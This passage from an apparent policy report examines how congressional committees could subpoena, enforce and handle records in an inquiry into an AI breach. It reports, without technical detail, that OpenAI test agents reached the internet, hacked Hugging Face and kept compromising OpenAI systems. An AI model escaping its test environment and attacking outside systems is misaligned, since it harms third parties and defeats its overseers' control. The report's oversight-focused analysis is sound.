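Those considerations do not normally protect companies. They arose from the rivalry between two branches of government, and the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the opinion to suggest that the Court meant to change the rules for other investigations. But the subpoenas in *Mazars* went to private companies, Trump's banks and accountants, and the considerations applied because those companies held his papers. If a committee asked OpenAI for records of its dealings with the White House over the September accord,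 the president might claim some of that protection, though his claim would be weaker for correspondence about official business than for his own bank statements.

*Mazars* also illustrates an exception to the rule against challenging a subpoena in advance. When a committee demands records from a third party, the person whose interests are at stake can sue the third party to stop it from complying. If a committee subpoenaed Anthropic's data from its vendor Irregular, Anthropic could try suing Irregular. A chair may therefore get the records sooner by asking the developer for its own copies at the same time.

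### Who can issue a subpoena

House and Senate rules let every standing committee and subcommittee issue subpoenas, but each committee decides who may issue them. Nearly all House committees let the chair do so alone, usually after telling or consulting the ranking member. So Garcia at Oversight or Raskin at Judiciary could probably subpoena OpenAI without a vote once their committees have adopted rules. The House can also authorise a chair to issue subpoenas before then, as it did for certain Judiciary subpoenas in January 2025.

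Senate chairs have less freedom to issue subpoenas. Only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can do so without the ranking member's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those two chairs need only give notice. The Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence committees need agreement between the parties or a vote.

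Hawley's subcommittee is part of Homeland Security, but that exception does not cover it. To compel Altman to attend in September, Hawley would have needed a vote, help from full committee chair Rand Paul, or the consent of his ranking member, Kim. He could probably have obtained Kim's consent, since Kim wanted companies to disclose more. Hassan, the full committee's expected chair, will not need anyone's consent, and neither will whoever leads the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

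Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on that subcommittee, already seems to be using this prospect to press SpaceX. On 22 October he asked the company for records about restrictions on Ukraine's access to its satellite services. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Senate NVIDIA Hearing as 'Fake'* (2026) reported his complaint that SpaceX's reply of 16 November left key questions unanswered and that the company had produced no responsive records. In a second letter on 24 November, he set a deadline of 4 January 2027 and warned that the subcommittee could consider other ways to secure compliance. Democrats take control of the Senate the day before that deadline. SpaceX could ignore him with little legal risk in November, but if he becomes chair, he could subpoena the same records that week.

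A new Congress affects House and Senate subpoenas differently. Some court decisions suggest that a House subpoena expires when the Congress that issued it ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contempt Actions in the 118th Congress* (2025). A new House usually reissues those it still wants to enforce. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body because only a third of its members face election at a time, and a lawsuit over a Senate subpoena can continue if the committee tells the court it still wants the evidence. These rules do not cover the August and September letters to OpenAI, which the new chairs will have to turn into subpoenas themselves.

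A committee that wants sworn evidence from engineers also needs the power to take depositions. The House's standing rules give this power only to the Oversight Committee. The outgoing House extended it to nearly every committee for two years, and the new House will have to do so again if those committees are to keep it. Of the Senate committees most likely to investigate an AI breach, Commerce, Homeland Security and Homeland Security's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations appear to have this power. House Oversight's rules bar lawyers for anyone except the witness from depositions, so an engineer can answer without the company's lawyer listening.

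### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

A company that refuses to comply with a subpoena is in contempt of Congress, but the House or Senate must act to enforce it. The chamber can refer the case for prosecution, sue for the evidence or use its own power to detain people.

| | Criminal contempt | Civil action | Inherent contempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | 2 U.S.C. 192 and 194 | 28 U.S.C. 1365 for the Senate; court decisions for the House | Implied by the Constitution |
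| Votes | Committee, then by custom the full chamber | Committee and full Senate; in the House, a floor vote or approval by a group of its leaders | Full chamber, to order an arrest and later to find the witness guilty |
| Next step | A US attorney decides whether to seek an indictment | A federal judge decides whether the company must comply | The Sergeant at Arms detains the witness, and the chamber holds a trial |
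| Likely result | Up to a year in prison and a fine, but not necessarily the evidence | An order to produce the evidence, backed by penalties for contempt of court | Detention until the witness complies or the Congress ends |
| Recent timing | Two months to a referral in the Steward case, with no charge nearly two years later | Six months to a lawsuit and ten to a court order in the Backpage case | No use since the 1930s |
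| Needs the Justice Department? | Yes | No | No |

**Criminal contempt.** The closest recent precedent for an AI executive defying a subpoena is the case of Ralph de la Torre, who ran Steward Health Care, a private hospital chain that went bankrupt in 2024. A Senate committee subpoenaed him on 25 July 2024, but he did not attend the hearing. The committee voted 20–0 on 19 September to hold him in contempt, and six days later the full Senate unanimously referred him for prosecution. It was the first time in 53 years that the Senate had held anyone in criminal contempt (Inside Political Law, *An Empty Chair and a Not So Empty Threat*, 2024).

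Congress completed its part of the contempt process within two months. On 6 August 2026, the committee's Republican chair and its ranking member, Bernie Sanders, complained to the attorney general that the US attorney "has not yet acted", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Sanders, Cassidy request DOJ update on contempt status of former Steward*. Healthcare Dive reported that the Justice Department considers prosecutors free to ignore contempt referrals. The delay began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, so party politics cannot fully explain it.

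Politics does matter in other cases. The Justice Department declined to prosecute its own head, Merrick Garland, after the House held him in contempt in 2024. It had won convictions of Trump allies Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol. Under Trump it stopped defending Navarro's conviction, as Roll Call's *US moves to wipe out Stephen Bannon contempt of Congress case* (2026) reported, and in February it asked a judge to dismiss Bannon's case. The judge refused in August, and the department asked again in November, according to Mallin's *DOJ again moves to dismiss Steve Bannon's contempt of Congress conviction*. It argued in part that Bannon had advised a president and believed that executive privilege protected him. Altman and Amodei could not make that argument, but a Democratic committee still could not count on this department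 to charge either of them.

The law favours Congress. A refusal counts as wilful if it is deliberate, even if the witness acted in good faith. A federal appeals court upheld Navarro's contempt conviction in July 2026 even though the government no longer defended it. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026) advises recipients that their conduct before the deadline, including whether they raise objections and talk to the committee, may count in a later contempt case. A developer with good lawyers will therefore usually send some documents, object to the rest and keep negotiating rather than refuse outright.

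**Civil action.** A lawsuit is slower to start, but it can produce the evidence. The best precedent is the case of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex, including some for trafficked children. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Portman with Claire McCaskill as ranking member, subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer. After he objected, the subcommittee withdrew the subpoena and served a narrower one on 1 October 2015. Ferrer claimed that the First Amendment protected the company's decisions about which advertisements to run, and skipped a hearing in November.

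The Senate voted 96–0 on 17 March 2016 to sue Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising website Backpage, for documents that a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed. Its lawyers filed the suit twelve days later, seeking documents under three of the subpoena's eight requests. A judge ordered Ferrer to comply on 5 August, and on 13 September the Supreme Court refused to delay the order while he appealed. The subcommittee's staff eventually reviewed more than a million pages. Their report, in January 2017, showed that Backpage had deleted words suggesting a person was underage from advertisements and then published them. Congress changed the law on such websites in April 2018.

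The case is encouraging for anyone who wants OpenAI's internal messages. Ferrer had a constitutional argument and a lot to lose, and the subcommittee still got the documents within about a year. But no senator opposed the lawsuit. Senators can usually block a resolution by prolonging debate unless 60 vote to end it, so a chair may need support from the other party. The Homeland Security committee split along party lines in August when it voted to hold the former health official Anthony Fauci in contempt (McDaniel, 2026, *Senate Homeland Security committee votes to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress*). Democrats would struggle to get a lawsuit against an AI developer through the Senate if senators split the same way.

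The House can authorize a lawsuit to enforce a subpoena by simple majority, or with the approval of a group of five leaders, three of them from the majority party. However, no statute expressly lets the House sue. In a dispute over testimony from Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, an appeals court ruled that the House had standing to sue. A smaller panel of judges then held that the House still needed a statute authorizing the suit, but the full court later set that decision aside as part of a settlement. An AI developer could raise the same objection and spend months litigating it, so a Senate committee is the better choice for subpoenaing a company that is likely to fight.

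Under its **inherent contempt** power, each chamber can also arrest and detain a witness on its own authority. The House first did this in 1795. The Supreme Court accepts the power, and in 1935 it allowed the Senate to punish a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers from his files, even though a client had already destroyed some of them. A chamber could therefore punish an executive who destroys subpoenaed logs, even if they can no longer be produced.

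Inherent contempt, in which a chamber itself tries and detains a witness, is the only enforcement route that needs neither a prosecutor nor a judge at the start, though a detained executive would immediately ask a judge for release. Neither chamber has used it since the 1930s. A trial would take up floor time, and few members would want to defend jailing a chief executive in the Capitol. Some reformers would rather have the chamber impose fines, but the courts have not tested whether it can do that today.

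Witnesses often give in before enforcement goes far. Bill and Hillary Clinton refused to testify in a House inquiry until a committee voted to recommend contempt, then offered depositions shortly before the full House was due to act, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks to dismiss Steve Bannon's criminal charges*. In 1996 the White House delivered disputed documents on the day of a planned contempt vote.

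But members may decide not to enforce a subpoena. In 1971 a House committee voted 25–13 to recommend contempt against Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, for withholding unused film from a documentary. The full House sent the matter back to the committee, partly because members worried about press freedom. A committee should know whether it has the votes before it threatens a company with contempt, because other companies will be more likely to delay complying if the threat fails.

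### False answers and destroyed records

A company that replies to Congress has to tell the truth, whether or not it is under oath. Perjury covers false statements under oath before a properly constituted committee. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers unsworn lies and deliberate concealment in an investigation carried out under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress". That statute applies to interviews with committee staff and, in all likelihood, to written answers to a chair. Its maximum sentence is normally five years.

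A false answer to the letter that Casar and his colleagues sent OpenAI in August would probably not have broken this law. They wrote as individual minority members, and neither chamber's rules give individual members authority to investigate a company. They might argue that a member's office is an "office of the Congress", but the statute also requires the investigation to follow the chamber's rules. Blumenthal has a better argument when he writes as a ranking member, because his subcommittee's rules have let minority staff open preliminary inquiries. Hawley had the strongest argument of the three because he wrote as a chair.

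Because leaving a question blank is not lying, OpenAI could ignore Casar's question about its models' risk classification without committing an offence, and it could probably do the same with a voluntary letter from a chair. A new chair should therefore resend any August questions that still matter, even those OpenAI answered, so that the company has to repeat or correct its answers under a law with penalties.

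Destroying evidence can be a crime even before a subpoena arrives. 18 U.S.C. 1505 makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an inquiry by either chamber or its committees, which expressly includes concealing, altering or destroying documents. "Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, so routine deletion would not qualify. A letter asking the company to preserve its records makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. As with contempt, only the Justice Department can bring charges.

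### The right to silence and the price of immunity

The Fifth Amendment lets people, including innocent people, refuse to answer a question if a truthful answer could help convict them of a crime. Engineers and executives who ran the July tests might have reason to invoke it, since computer intrusion is a crime and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

They would still have to appear. De la Torre sued the committee, arguing that the Senate had violated his right to silence by calling him to a public hearing. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that hears most disputes of this kind, called his arguments "wholly meritless". The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits over their legislative acts, which include issuing a subpoena. The practical lesson for executives is the title of Arnold & Porter's *Congressional Witnesses Must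 Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026). De la Torre could have refused individual questions at the hearing, and he can still raise a constitutional defence if prosecutors charge him.

The Supreme Court decided in 1906 that a company has no right to silence. An executive who holds the company's records cannot withhold them by invoking a personal right to silence. Ferrer and his colleagues declined to answer questions at the hearing in January 2017, but the subcommittee already had their emails. The same approach should work with an AI developer. If the managers who handled the June alarm stay silent, the messages they sent that day will still show much of what they knew.

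If a committee needs information that only a silent witness can provide, it can obtain immunity for that person. Two-thirds of the full committee must approve, and the committee must notify the attorney general at least ten days before asking a federal court for an order. The attorney general can delay the order by up to 20 more days but cannot veto it. Once the court issues the order, the witness must answer. Prosecutors may not use the testimony, or anything they learn from it, in a criminal case against the witness, except one for lying under the order. The immunity does not cover civil cases, so it would not keep the testimony out of California's lawsuit.

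The risk of granting immunity became clear after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in July 1987, on live television. A jury convicted him of three crimes in 1989. In *United States v. North* (1990), the appeals court set the convictions aside because the trial judge had not made sure that the witnesses were uninfluenced by North's testimony. The prosecutors had avoided the testimony themselves, but the court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1991, after a key witness said that watching North had affected his own testimony.

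In an investigation of OpenAI, the person who most needs immunity may be a junior engineer who can explain why a test continued, and prosecutors might not want to charge that person anyway. Immunity for a senior executive would be much harder to justify unless the documents had already shown that nobody was likely to bring a case. Taking the testimony in private would also help because future witnesses could not watch it.

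### Vendors abroad

A subpoena has little force outside the United States. The House rule covers people and organisations "within the United States", and neither chamber has a reliable way to compel a foreign company with no American presence to comply. This could matter in AI cases, since Irregular has its roots in Israel and OpenAI's agents left thousands of messages on a German website.

Usually the American developer will have what the committee needs. A subpoena can cover records that a company controls even if they are held elsewhere, so a committee can subpoena Anthropic for its contract with Irregular, the instructions it sent and any logs it has a right to collect. If the vendor has an American office, the committee can serve that office, although the two companies may argue about which of them controls the files. Otherwise the committee has to rely on the vendor's voluntary cooperation.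 Hugging Face had good reasons to publish what it knew, but a vendor that made a mistake would have fewer reasons to disclose it.

### If a developer refused in January 2027

Suppose the new chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenas an AI developer on 26 January for internal messages about two alarms, due by 16 February. The company sends its public reports and keeps objecting to everything else. The table applies the intervals from the Backpage case, then shows what would happen if the full Senate voted as quickly as it did on Steward.

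| Step | At Backpage's pace | With a vote at Steward's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee serves the subpoena | 26 January 2027 | 26 January 2027 |
| Senate votes to sue | Mid-July 2027 | Late March 2027 |
| Senate's lawyers file the case | Late July 2027 | Mid-April 2027 |
| Judge orders the company to comply | Early December 2027 | Mid-August 2027 |
| Supreme Court refuses to delay the order | Early January 2028 | Late September 2027 |

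The faster schedule is optimistic because De la Torre had only missed a hearing. In a dispute over documents, the chair must rule on each objection before asking the Senate to act. A judge might also take longer over a new argument, such as the claim that a model's instructions are protected speech. But an AI developer with government contracts and investors to reassure would have more reason to settle than Backpage, which spent months defending its whole business.

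The committee can shorten the wait by requesting fewer records. The Senate sued Backpage over only three of its eight requests, and those three produced the evidence that mattered. A subpoena for messages sent on 27 June and in the first week of July would be easier to defend in court than one for every log since the company's founding. During a lawsuit against one company, the staff could still question former employees, Hugging Face and vendors.

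The Senate could also refer the responsible executives for prosecution in late March. If the US attorney treated the referral like de la Torre's, it would still be pending in early 2029. A new president will have taken office by then, and the new administration could take it up. A referral does not lapse when a Congress ends, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so an executive who defied the subpoena on 16 February 2027 could be charged until February 2032.

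## What companies may withhold and what committees should keep secret

A company that complies with a subpoena will usually ask to withhold some documents and ask the committee not to publish others. Lawyers tend to make both requests in one letter and call all the documents "confidential", but a document can deserve one kind of protection without the other. For example, a committee may need to read the details of an unfixed software flaw, but publishing them would be reckless. A company has a respectable argument for withholding a lawyer's memo about the risk of a lawsuit, even though publishing the memo might embarrass only the company.

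### Legal advice and work prepared for a lawsuit

Companies usually withhold documents on one of two grounds developed by the courts. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare because of a current or expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. An OpenAI engineer who told the company's lawyers about the alarm of 27 June could decline to repeat that conversation, but could not use the privilege to avoid saying when the alarm went off.

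Committees say that neither doctrine binds them, because judges developed both for use in court and the Constitution guarantees neither. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1995 that accepting a claim under either doctrine "rests in the sound discretion of a congressional committee", even where a court would uphold it. Training slides from the Levin Center (2023) trace the same position through 2007, 2014 and 2017. Bopp and Lay (2013) reached the same conclusion, and David Rapallo, a former staff director of the House Oversight Committee, defended it at length in *House Rules* (2022).

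Company lawyers can now cite *Mazars* to support withholding privileged material from Congress. In that case, the Supreme Court remarked that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood to retain" protections such as attorney-client privilege. The remark is not binding because the case was not about privilege, but a judge might still follow it.

Courts have avoided deciding whether Congress must honor attorney-client privilege. In 2016 a federal judge rejected Backpage's privilege objections to a Senate subpoena but did not establish that Congress may ignore a valid claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Attorney-Client Privilege Tips for Congressional Investigations*. In 2022 John Eastman, a lawyer who had advised Trump, sued to keep his emails from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. The committee asked the judge to rule on his privilege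 claims. According to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations*, the committee won because privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, but it reserved its argument that the decision belonged to Congress.

Most privilege disputes are settled by negotiation. The company hands over the documents it does not contest and lists the rest in a privilege log, which gives each document's date, author, recipients and reason for withholding. Committee staff challenge the weak entries, and the company often hands over some of those documents or lets staff read them without keeping copies. Committees typically honour claims after this kind of bargaining, according to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege*, but they maintain that the chair has the final say. If the chair overrules a claim and the company still refuses, the committee can seek to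 hold it in contempt.

Committee chairs occasionally demand documents that companies claim are privileged, and then publish them. In 1998 Thomas Bliley, the Republican chair of the House Commerce Committee, subpoenaed about 39,000 documents that tobacco companies had tried to keep out of a lawsuit as privileged. The companies delivered them, and the committee put them on the internet.

A company may prefer an order to a request, because if it gives Congress a privileged document voluntarily, its opponents in court can argue that it has given up the privilege. OpenAI is fighting California's lawsuit, so its lawyers may well object to a demand, ask the chair to overrule them in writing, and comply only then. A chair who wants the document should be willing to overrule the objection.

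### Forensic reports and the Capital One ruling

Privilege matters more in a breach inquiry than in most others because an outside law firm often hires the security experts and receives their report. Companies arrange this because they expect lawsuits after a breach. They then claim the report is protected as work product, although it may be the best account of how the intruders got in.

The leading case concerns the American bank Capital One, whose 2019 breach exposed the data of 106 million applicants, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020). The bank had kept the forensic firm Mandiant on retainer since November 2015, partly to respond quickly to such incidents, as Willkie's *Capital One ordered to produce forensic report of data breach investigation* (2020) explains. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed its own agreement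 with Mandiant for much the same work, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. When customers sued, Capital One refused to give them the report.

On 26 May 2020 a magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce the report, and a district judge upheld the order on 25 June. The court asked whether Mandiant would have written substantially the same report "but for" the litigation, as a commentary on the legal site JD Supra put it. Capital One had to prove that Mandiant would not have, and it failed to do so. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants, which made it look more like an ordinary business document than advice for a trial.

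The Capital One ruling does not bind Congress or other courts, and some judges have protected similar reports. But it gives a committee chair a defensible basis for overruling a privilege claim without relying on Congress's disputed power to ignore privilege altogether. The staff should ask who hired the forensic firm, whether the firm already worked for the company, which budget paid for the investigation and who received the results. If the answers resemble Capital One's, a court would probably have rejected the claim too.

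Companies can adapt to the ruling. Another article on JD Supra warned that it creates conflicting incentives for companies that plan ahead for a breach, and suggested precautions such as running separate investigations for the engineers and the lawyers. A company might also tell its experts to brief the lawyers orally and write nothing down, which would be worse for everyone, including the engineers who have to fix the system. In that case, a committee should ask for the raw evidence and question the experts about the facts.

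A dispute over privilege could arise with OpenAI, which wrote in its technical report that it had engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to "validate key findings". OpenAI did not attach CrowdStrike's work to the report, and the public does not know whether CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's engineers or its lawyers. Courts generally do not let a company rely on a privileged document as proof while refusing to show it to the other side. A committee could fairly hold OpenAI to the same rule and ask to see what CrowdStrike validated.

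### The Salt Typhoon assessments

Senator Maria Cantwell, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee in the outgoing Congress, has been asking AT&T and Verizon for documents of this kind since June 2025, without success. She wants evidence that their networks are secure again after Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, broke into American telephone networks. Both companies confirmed that Mandiant had assessed their networks but refused to share the assessments. Yet both claimed that Mandiant's work supported their assurances, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert's Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*.

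In July she asked Mandiant instead, with a deadline of 6 August. Her letter praised the firm's long record of cooperating with Congress after major incidents. Nextgov's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026) reported that Mandiant declined after both telephone companies told it to. Its willingness to help had evidently depended on its clients' permission.

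On 3 February 2026 Cantwell asked the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, to call the two chief executives to a hearing. She wrote that the companies had given no compelling reason for hiding the assessments from Congress (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*). Cruz's office was unreceptive and pointed to a hearing the committee had held in December (Broadband Breakfast, *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry*, 2026). In September Cruz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create voluntary security standards for telephone companies, with optional certification (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). There is no public sign that Cantwell has received the assessments.

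No court has considered whether the assessments are privileged, because nobody has ordered the companies to produce them. That could change in January, when the committee's Democrats will have the votes to issue a subpoena. If Cantwell becomes chair, she should subpoena the two telephone companies as well as Mandiant, since a client might sue to stop Mandiant from complying.

### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

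AI developers are likely to claim trade secrets more often than privilege. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, such as how a developer trains a model. Trade secrecy gives a company no general right to refuse a congressional subpoena. Courts have allowed committees to receive commercial secrets, assuming that the committees will handle them responsibly.

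A trade secret claim can still persuade a chair to ask for less or to accept special handling. The chair should take it seriously, because a trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public. The company would have little recourse afterwards, since the Speech or Debate Clause covers committee reports as well as subpoenas. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), which arose after a House committee published a report on Washington's schools that named individual pupils, the Supreme Court held that the members and their staff were immune, though it left open a claim over distributing the report to the public. A company therefore has to negotiate protection before it hands anything over.

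A confidentiality agreement is an even weaker reason to withhold evidence. Two companies cannot put evidence beyond Congress's reach by contract, and most such contracts allow disclosure when the law requires it. But they still bind a vendor that has received only a letter requesting the evidence. If a senator asked Irregular by letter for Anthropic's instructions to it, Irregular could truthfully answer that its contract forbade it to share them. A subpoena would remove that excuse and protect Irregular from complaints by Anthropic.

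### What could cause harm if a committee published it

Some material is dangerous whatever the company's motives for hiding it.

| Material | What could go wrong | How a committee could use it | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws without a fix | Intruders could attack everyone who runs the software | Ask the software's maker when a fix will be ready | The type of flaw now, the details once users have had time to install the fix |
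| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | A thief could run the model without its safeguards | Leave them with the developer and have experts run the model there | How the model behaved |
| Personal data and passwords | Fraud and further break-ins | Ask for totals and categories, and check a sample if someone disputes them | How many people were affected and what kind of data was involved |
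| Transcripts of a successful attack | Other attackers could copy the method | Give technical staff the full text | A timeline, with quotations that leave out working commands |

A committee should never take possession of model weights, since it can answer every question in Hawley's or Casar's letters without them. It should be similarly cautious about source code, which Hawley requested. Staff may need to see the code that connected a test to the internet, or the code that scored the test, but they are unlikely to need the code for a whole training system.

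Transcripts are a harder case because the passages that would help an attacker may also show what the agents knew. Developers might also train later models on published transcripts, and those models could learn the attack techniques. But experience suggests that victims can safely publish a good deal. Less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the company published its own account, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

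### Reading rooms, annexes and delay

The most restrictive arrangement is a reading room, where committee staff can examine documents and take notes but cannot take copies away. METR's reviewers read OpenAI's transcripts on the company's premises. House rules give every member access to a committee's records, so a document is less likely to spread if it stays with the company. But the company can see what the staff look up, and the staff cannot easily compare its files with anyone else's. METR received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and a reading room without good search tools would be almost useless for that much material.

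Alternatively, the committee can take copies and limit access to named staff from both parties. Senate rules allow the Senate to expel a senator or dismiss an employee who reveals a committee's confidential business. The Senate has expelled nobody since the Civil War, so the rule probably deters employees more than senators.

A classified annex, a secret supplement to a public report, suits an inquiry that relies on intelligence about a foreign government, but it is less useful for a company's own logs. The executive branch decides what is classified, and it can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so OpenAI's files would not normally qualify. A committee can instead write a confidential annex under its own rules. It should keep that annex short, because its contents will be of little use to the voters, engineers and other companies who might learn from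 the report.

It is best to redact most documents only after the committee's staff have read them in full. The staff draft their report, the company proposes cuts and gives reasons, and the chair decides. If the company makes the cuts before the staff see the documents, the committee has to guess what is missing. Seeing the draft also lets the company point out factual mistakes, which Equifax complained it had too little time to do.

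Details that are dangerous only temporarily can be published later instead of redacted. When OpenAI first admitted its role on 21 July, it promised more details about the vulnerabilities once its investigation was complete (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). It had privately told the software company JFrog about one flaw in JFrog's product on 6 July, and it described that flaw in its public report seven weeks later. A committee can follow the same practice, provided it sets a date for disclosure. Without one, a company that decides when its own investigation is complete could delay disclosure for a very long time.

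### The security of Congress's own computers

A company may reasonably doubt that Congress can keep its files safe. Cantwell's February letter cited reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers may have breached email accounts used by congressional staff. The victims of the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service included a member of Congress. AI attack transcripts on a committee's shared drive would be an attractive target for the same hackers.

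The committee should not accept sensitive material by email. Staff can keep it on encrypted computers with no internet connection, record who opens each file, and agree on a date for returning or destroying the copies. They should test these arrangements before the documents arrive, ideally with help from the chamber's security specialists. If the committee cannot do this, it should use a reading room. If security in Congress is poor, OpenAI would be justified in keeping the files on its own premises, but it should still let investigators read them there.

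### What OpenAI left out

Hawley's complaint about redactions mainly concerned the internal research model, which he called the "primary model involved in the attack", according to MeriTalk. The complaint is partly right, but the redactions are the less serious of two groups of missing details.

The visible redactions are in METR's report, which OpenAI could edit before publication. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name that one leading agent had given itself. Readers know roughly what is missing because METR marked these changes and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

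OpenAI's own report is harder to judge, because its omissions are not marked. Forlini found that it omitted the prompt (the instructions OpenAI gave the agents), all code, and the agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at Black Hat. It also contained very little about the internal model. A committee that asked only for unredacted copies of both reports would still not get the prompt.

### A test for a justified redaction

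A chair could deal with both groups by asking the same three questions about every cut or omission. Can the company name a specific harm that publication would cause? Is the information still secret? Have staff from both parties read the full text and confirmed that leaving the passage out would not change the findings? If all the answers are yes, the committee would omit the passage, mark the gap, give the reason in general terms and set a date to reconsider. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit would not count as harms, but the loss of a trade secret would if a paraphrase or an approximate figure could not prevent it.

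The limit on quoting the agents' reasoning is probably justified. Competitors might learn something from the raw text about how OpenAI trains its models, and a paraphrase preserves most of the meaning if staff have checked it against the original. Withholding the prompt is probably not justified. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use or adapt, so it is hard to see what secret OpenAI's version could contain. Withholding the internal model's risk classification is not justified either, because knowing the level would not help anyone carry out an attack.

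It is harder to decide whether OpenAI may withhold the amount of reasoning it allowed the agents. OpenAI disclosed only that some had far more than its customers can buy. An exact figure might interest competitors, but OpenAI also found that agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time and reasoning to spend on a task that might be impossible, so legislators considering limits on such tests would need at least a rough number. The staff should see the exact figure and publish a range.

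The main argument for this test is that it makes someone outside the company look at what the company wants to hide. It also gives developers a predictable rule, so their lawyers may hand over more. Marking where material was removed has little downside. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, a reader asked what OpenAI had removed, and METR's Lucas Sato replied with a short list that gave away no secrets: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report.

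Committee staff may publish a dangerous detail without recognising it, and they cannot take it back, whereas they can correct an excessive redaction later. Facts that are harmless on their own may also help an attacker when combined. Staff should therefore treat technical details more cautiously than management decisions. If they are unsure whether a command or a flaw is safe to publish, they should leave it out until an independent specialist has checked it. They can publish the time at which a manager learned of an alarm without this check.

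Another objection is that strict rules will make developers less willing to invite outsiders in. METR acknowledged that this worry affected some of its decisions while it was negotiating redactions. A committee with subpoena power depends less on a company's goodwill, so it can be stricter. Requiring both parties to agree could also let the minority block publication, so the chair should make the final decision and let the ranking member publish any disagreement.

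A new chair could try the test on METR's private report, which contains a hundred-odd quotations. In a few days, the staff could compare it with the public version and judge whether OpenAI's cuts mattered. They should request the private report from OpenAI before asking METR, which, like Mandiant, may feel unable to share it without a subpoena.

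## What an AI breach inquiry should cover and which records it needs

A committee that requests fewer, well-chosen documents will have fewer fights over privilege and redactions. By mid-September members of Congress had sent OpenAI at least 46 numbered questions about its agents: 23 from Casar and his colleagues, 16 from Hawley and seven from Blumenthal. A new chair who combined the three lists would repeat some questions and still miss others.

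### Five questions, and a test for everything else

An inquiry into a breach has to establish what happened, who knew what and when, what they decided, whom they told, and what law or practice should change. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*, reported that House Democrats sought similar information in August, asking for testimony on the causes of the incidents, any negligence by the companies, and the regulation that would prevent a repeat. Negligence is hard to prove directly, but records can show what people knew, what they decided and whom they told.

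Staff can test each request by writing down which of the five questions it helps answer and what the committee would do differently depending on the answer. In the letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the members asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its own safety policy, on what date, and whether the required safeguards were in place. That request passes the test because the answer could change what Congress does. If OpenAI ignored its policy, Congress might make such policies enforceable, and if the policy required nothing, Congress might set a minimum standard instead.

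Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. These questions also pass, because a law that relies on directors to supervise testing will achieve little if nobody tells them about the failures.

Other questions fail the test. House Democrats asked OpenAI to guarantee that no such incident would happen again, but the committee probably could not do much with either a yes or a no. According to MeriTalk, Hawley asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue". That is a good question for Congress to consider, but OpenAI's opinion on it is not evidence and is probably predictable.

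The last of the 23 questions, which asked what OpenAI still did not know about the incident, may be the most useful. An honest answer would show staff where to look next. If the company's own investigators had written down their doubts, those records would make a false answer easy to expose later.

### Why one week is too narrow

METR's reviewers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which made sense for a six-day study of the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. But a committee that examined only that week could describe the attack hour by hour and learn very little about the company's management, because the team that saw agents reach the internet saw this in late May, and the alarm that staff decided not to act on came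 on 27 June.

The inquiry should also cover events after 13 July. The agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date, and OpenAI did not link them to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. Investigators should establish why making that link took another week and how soon OpenAI contacted the other people affected. They included a customer of Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

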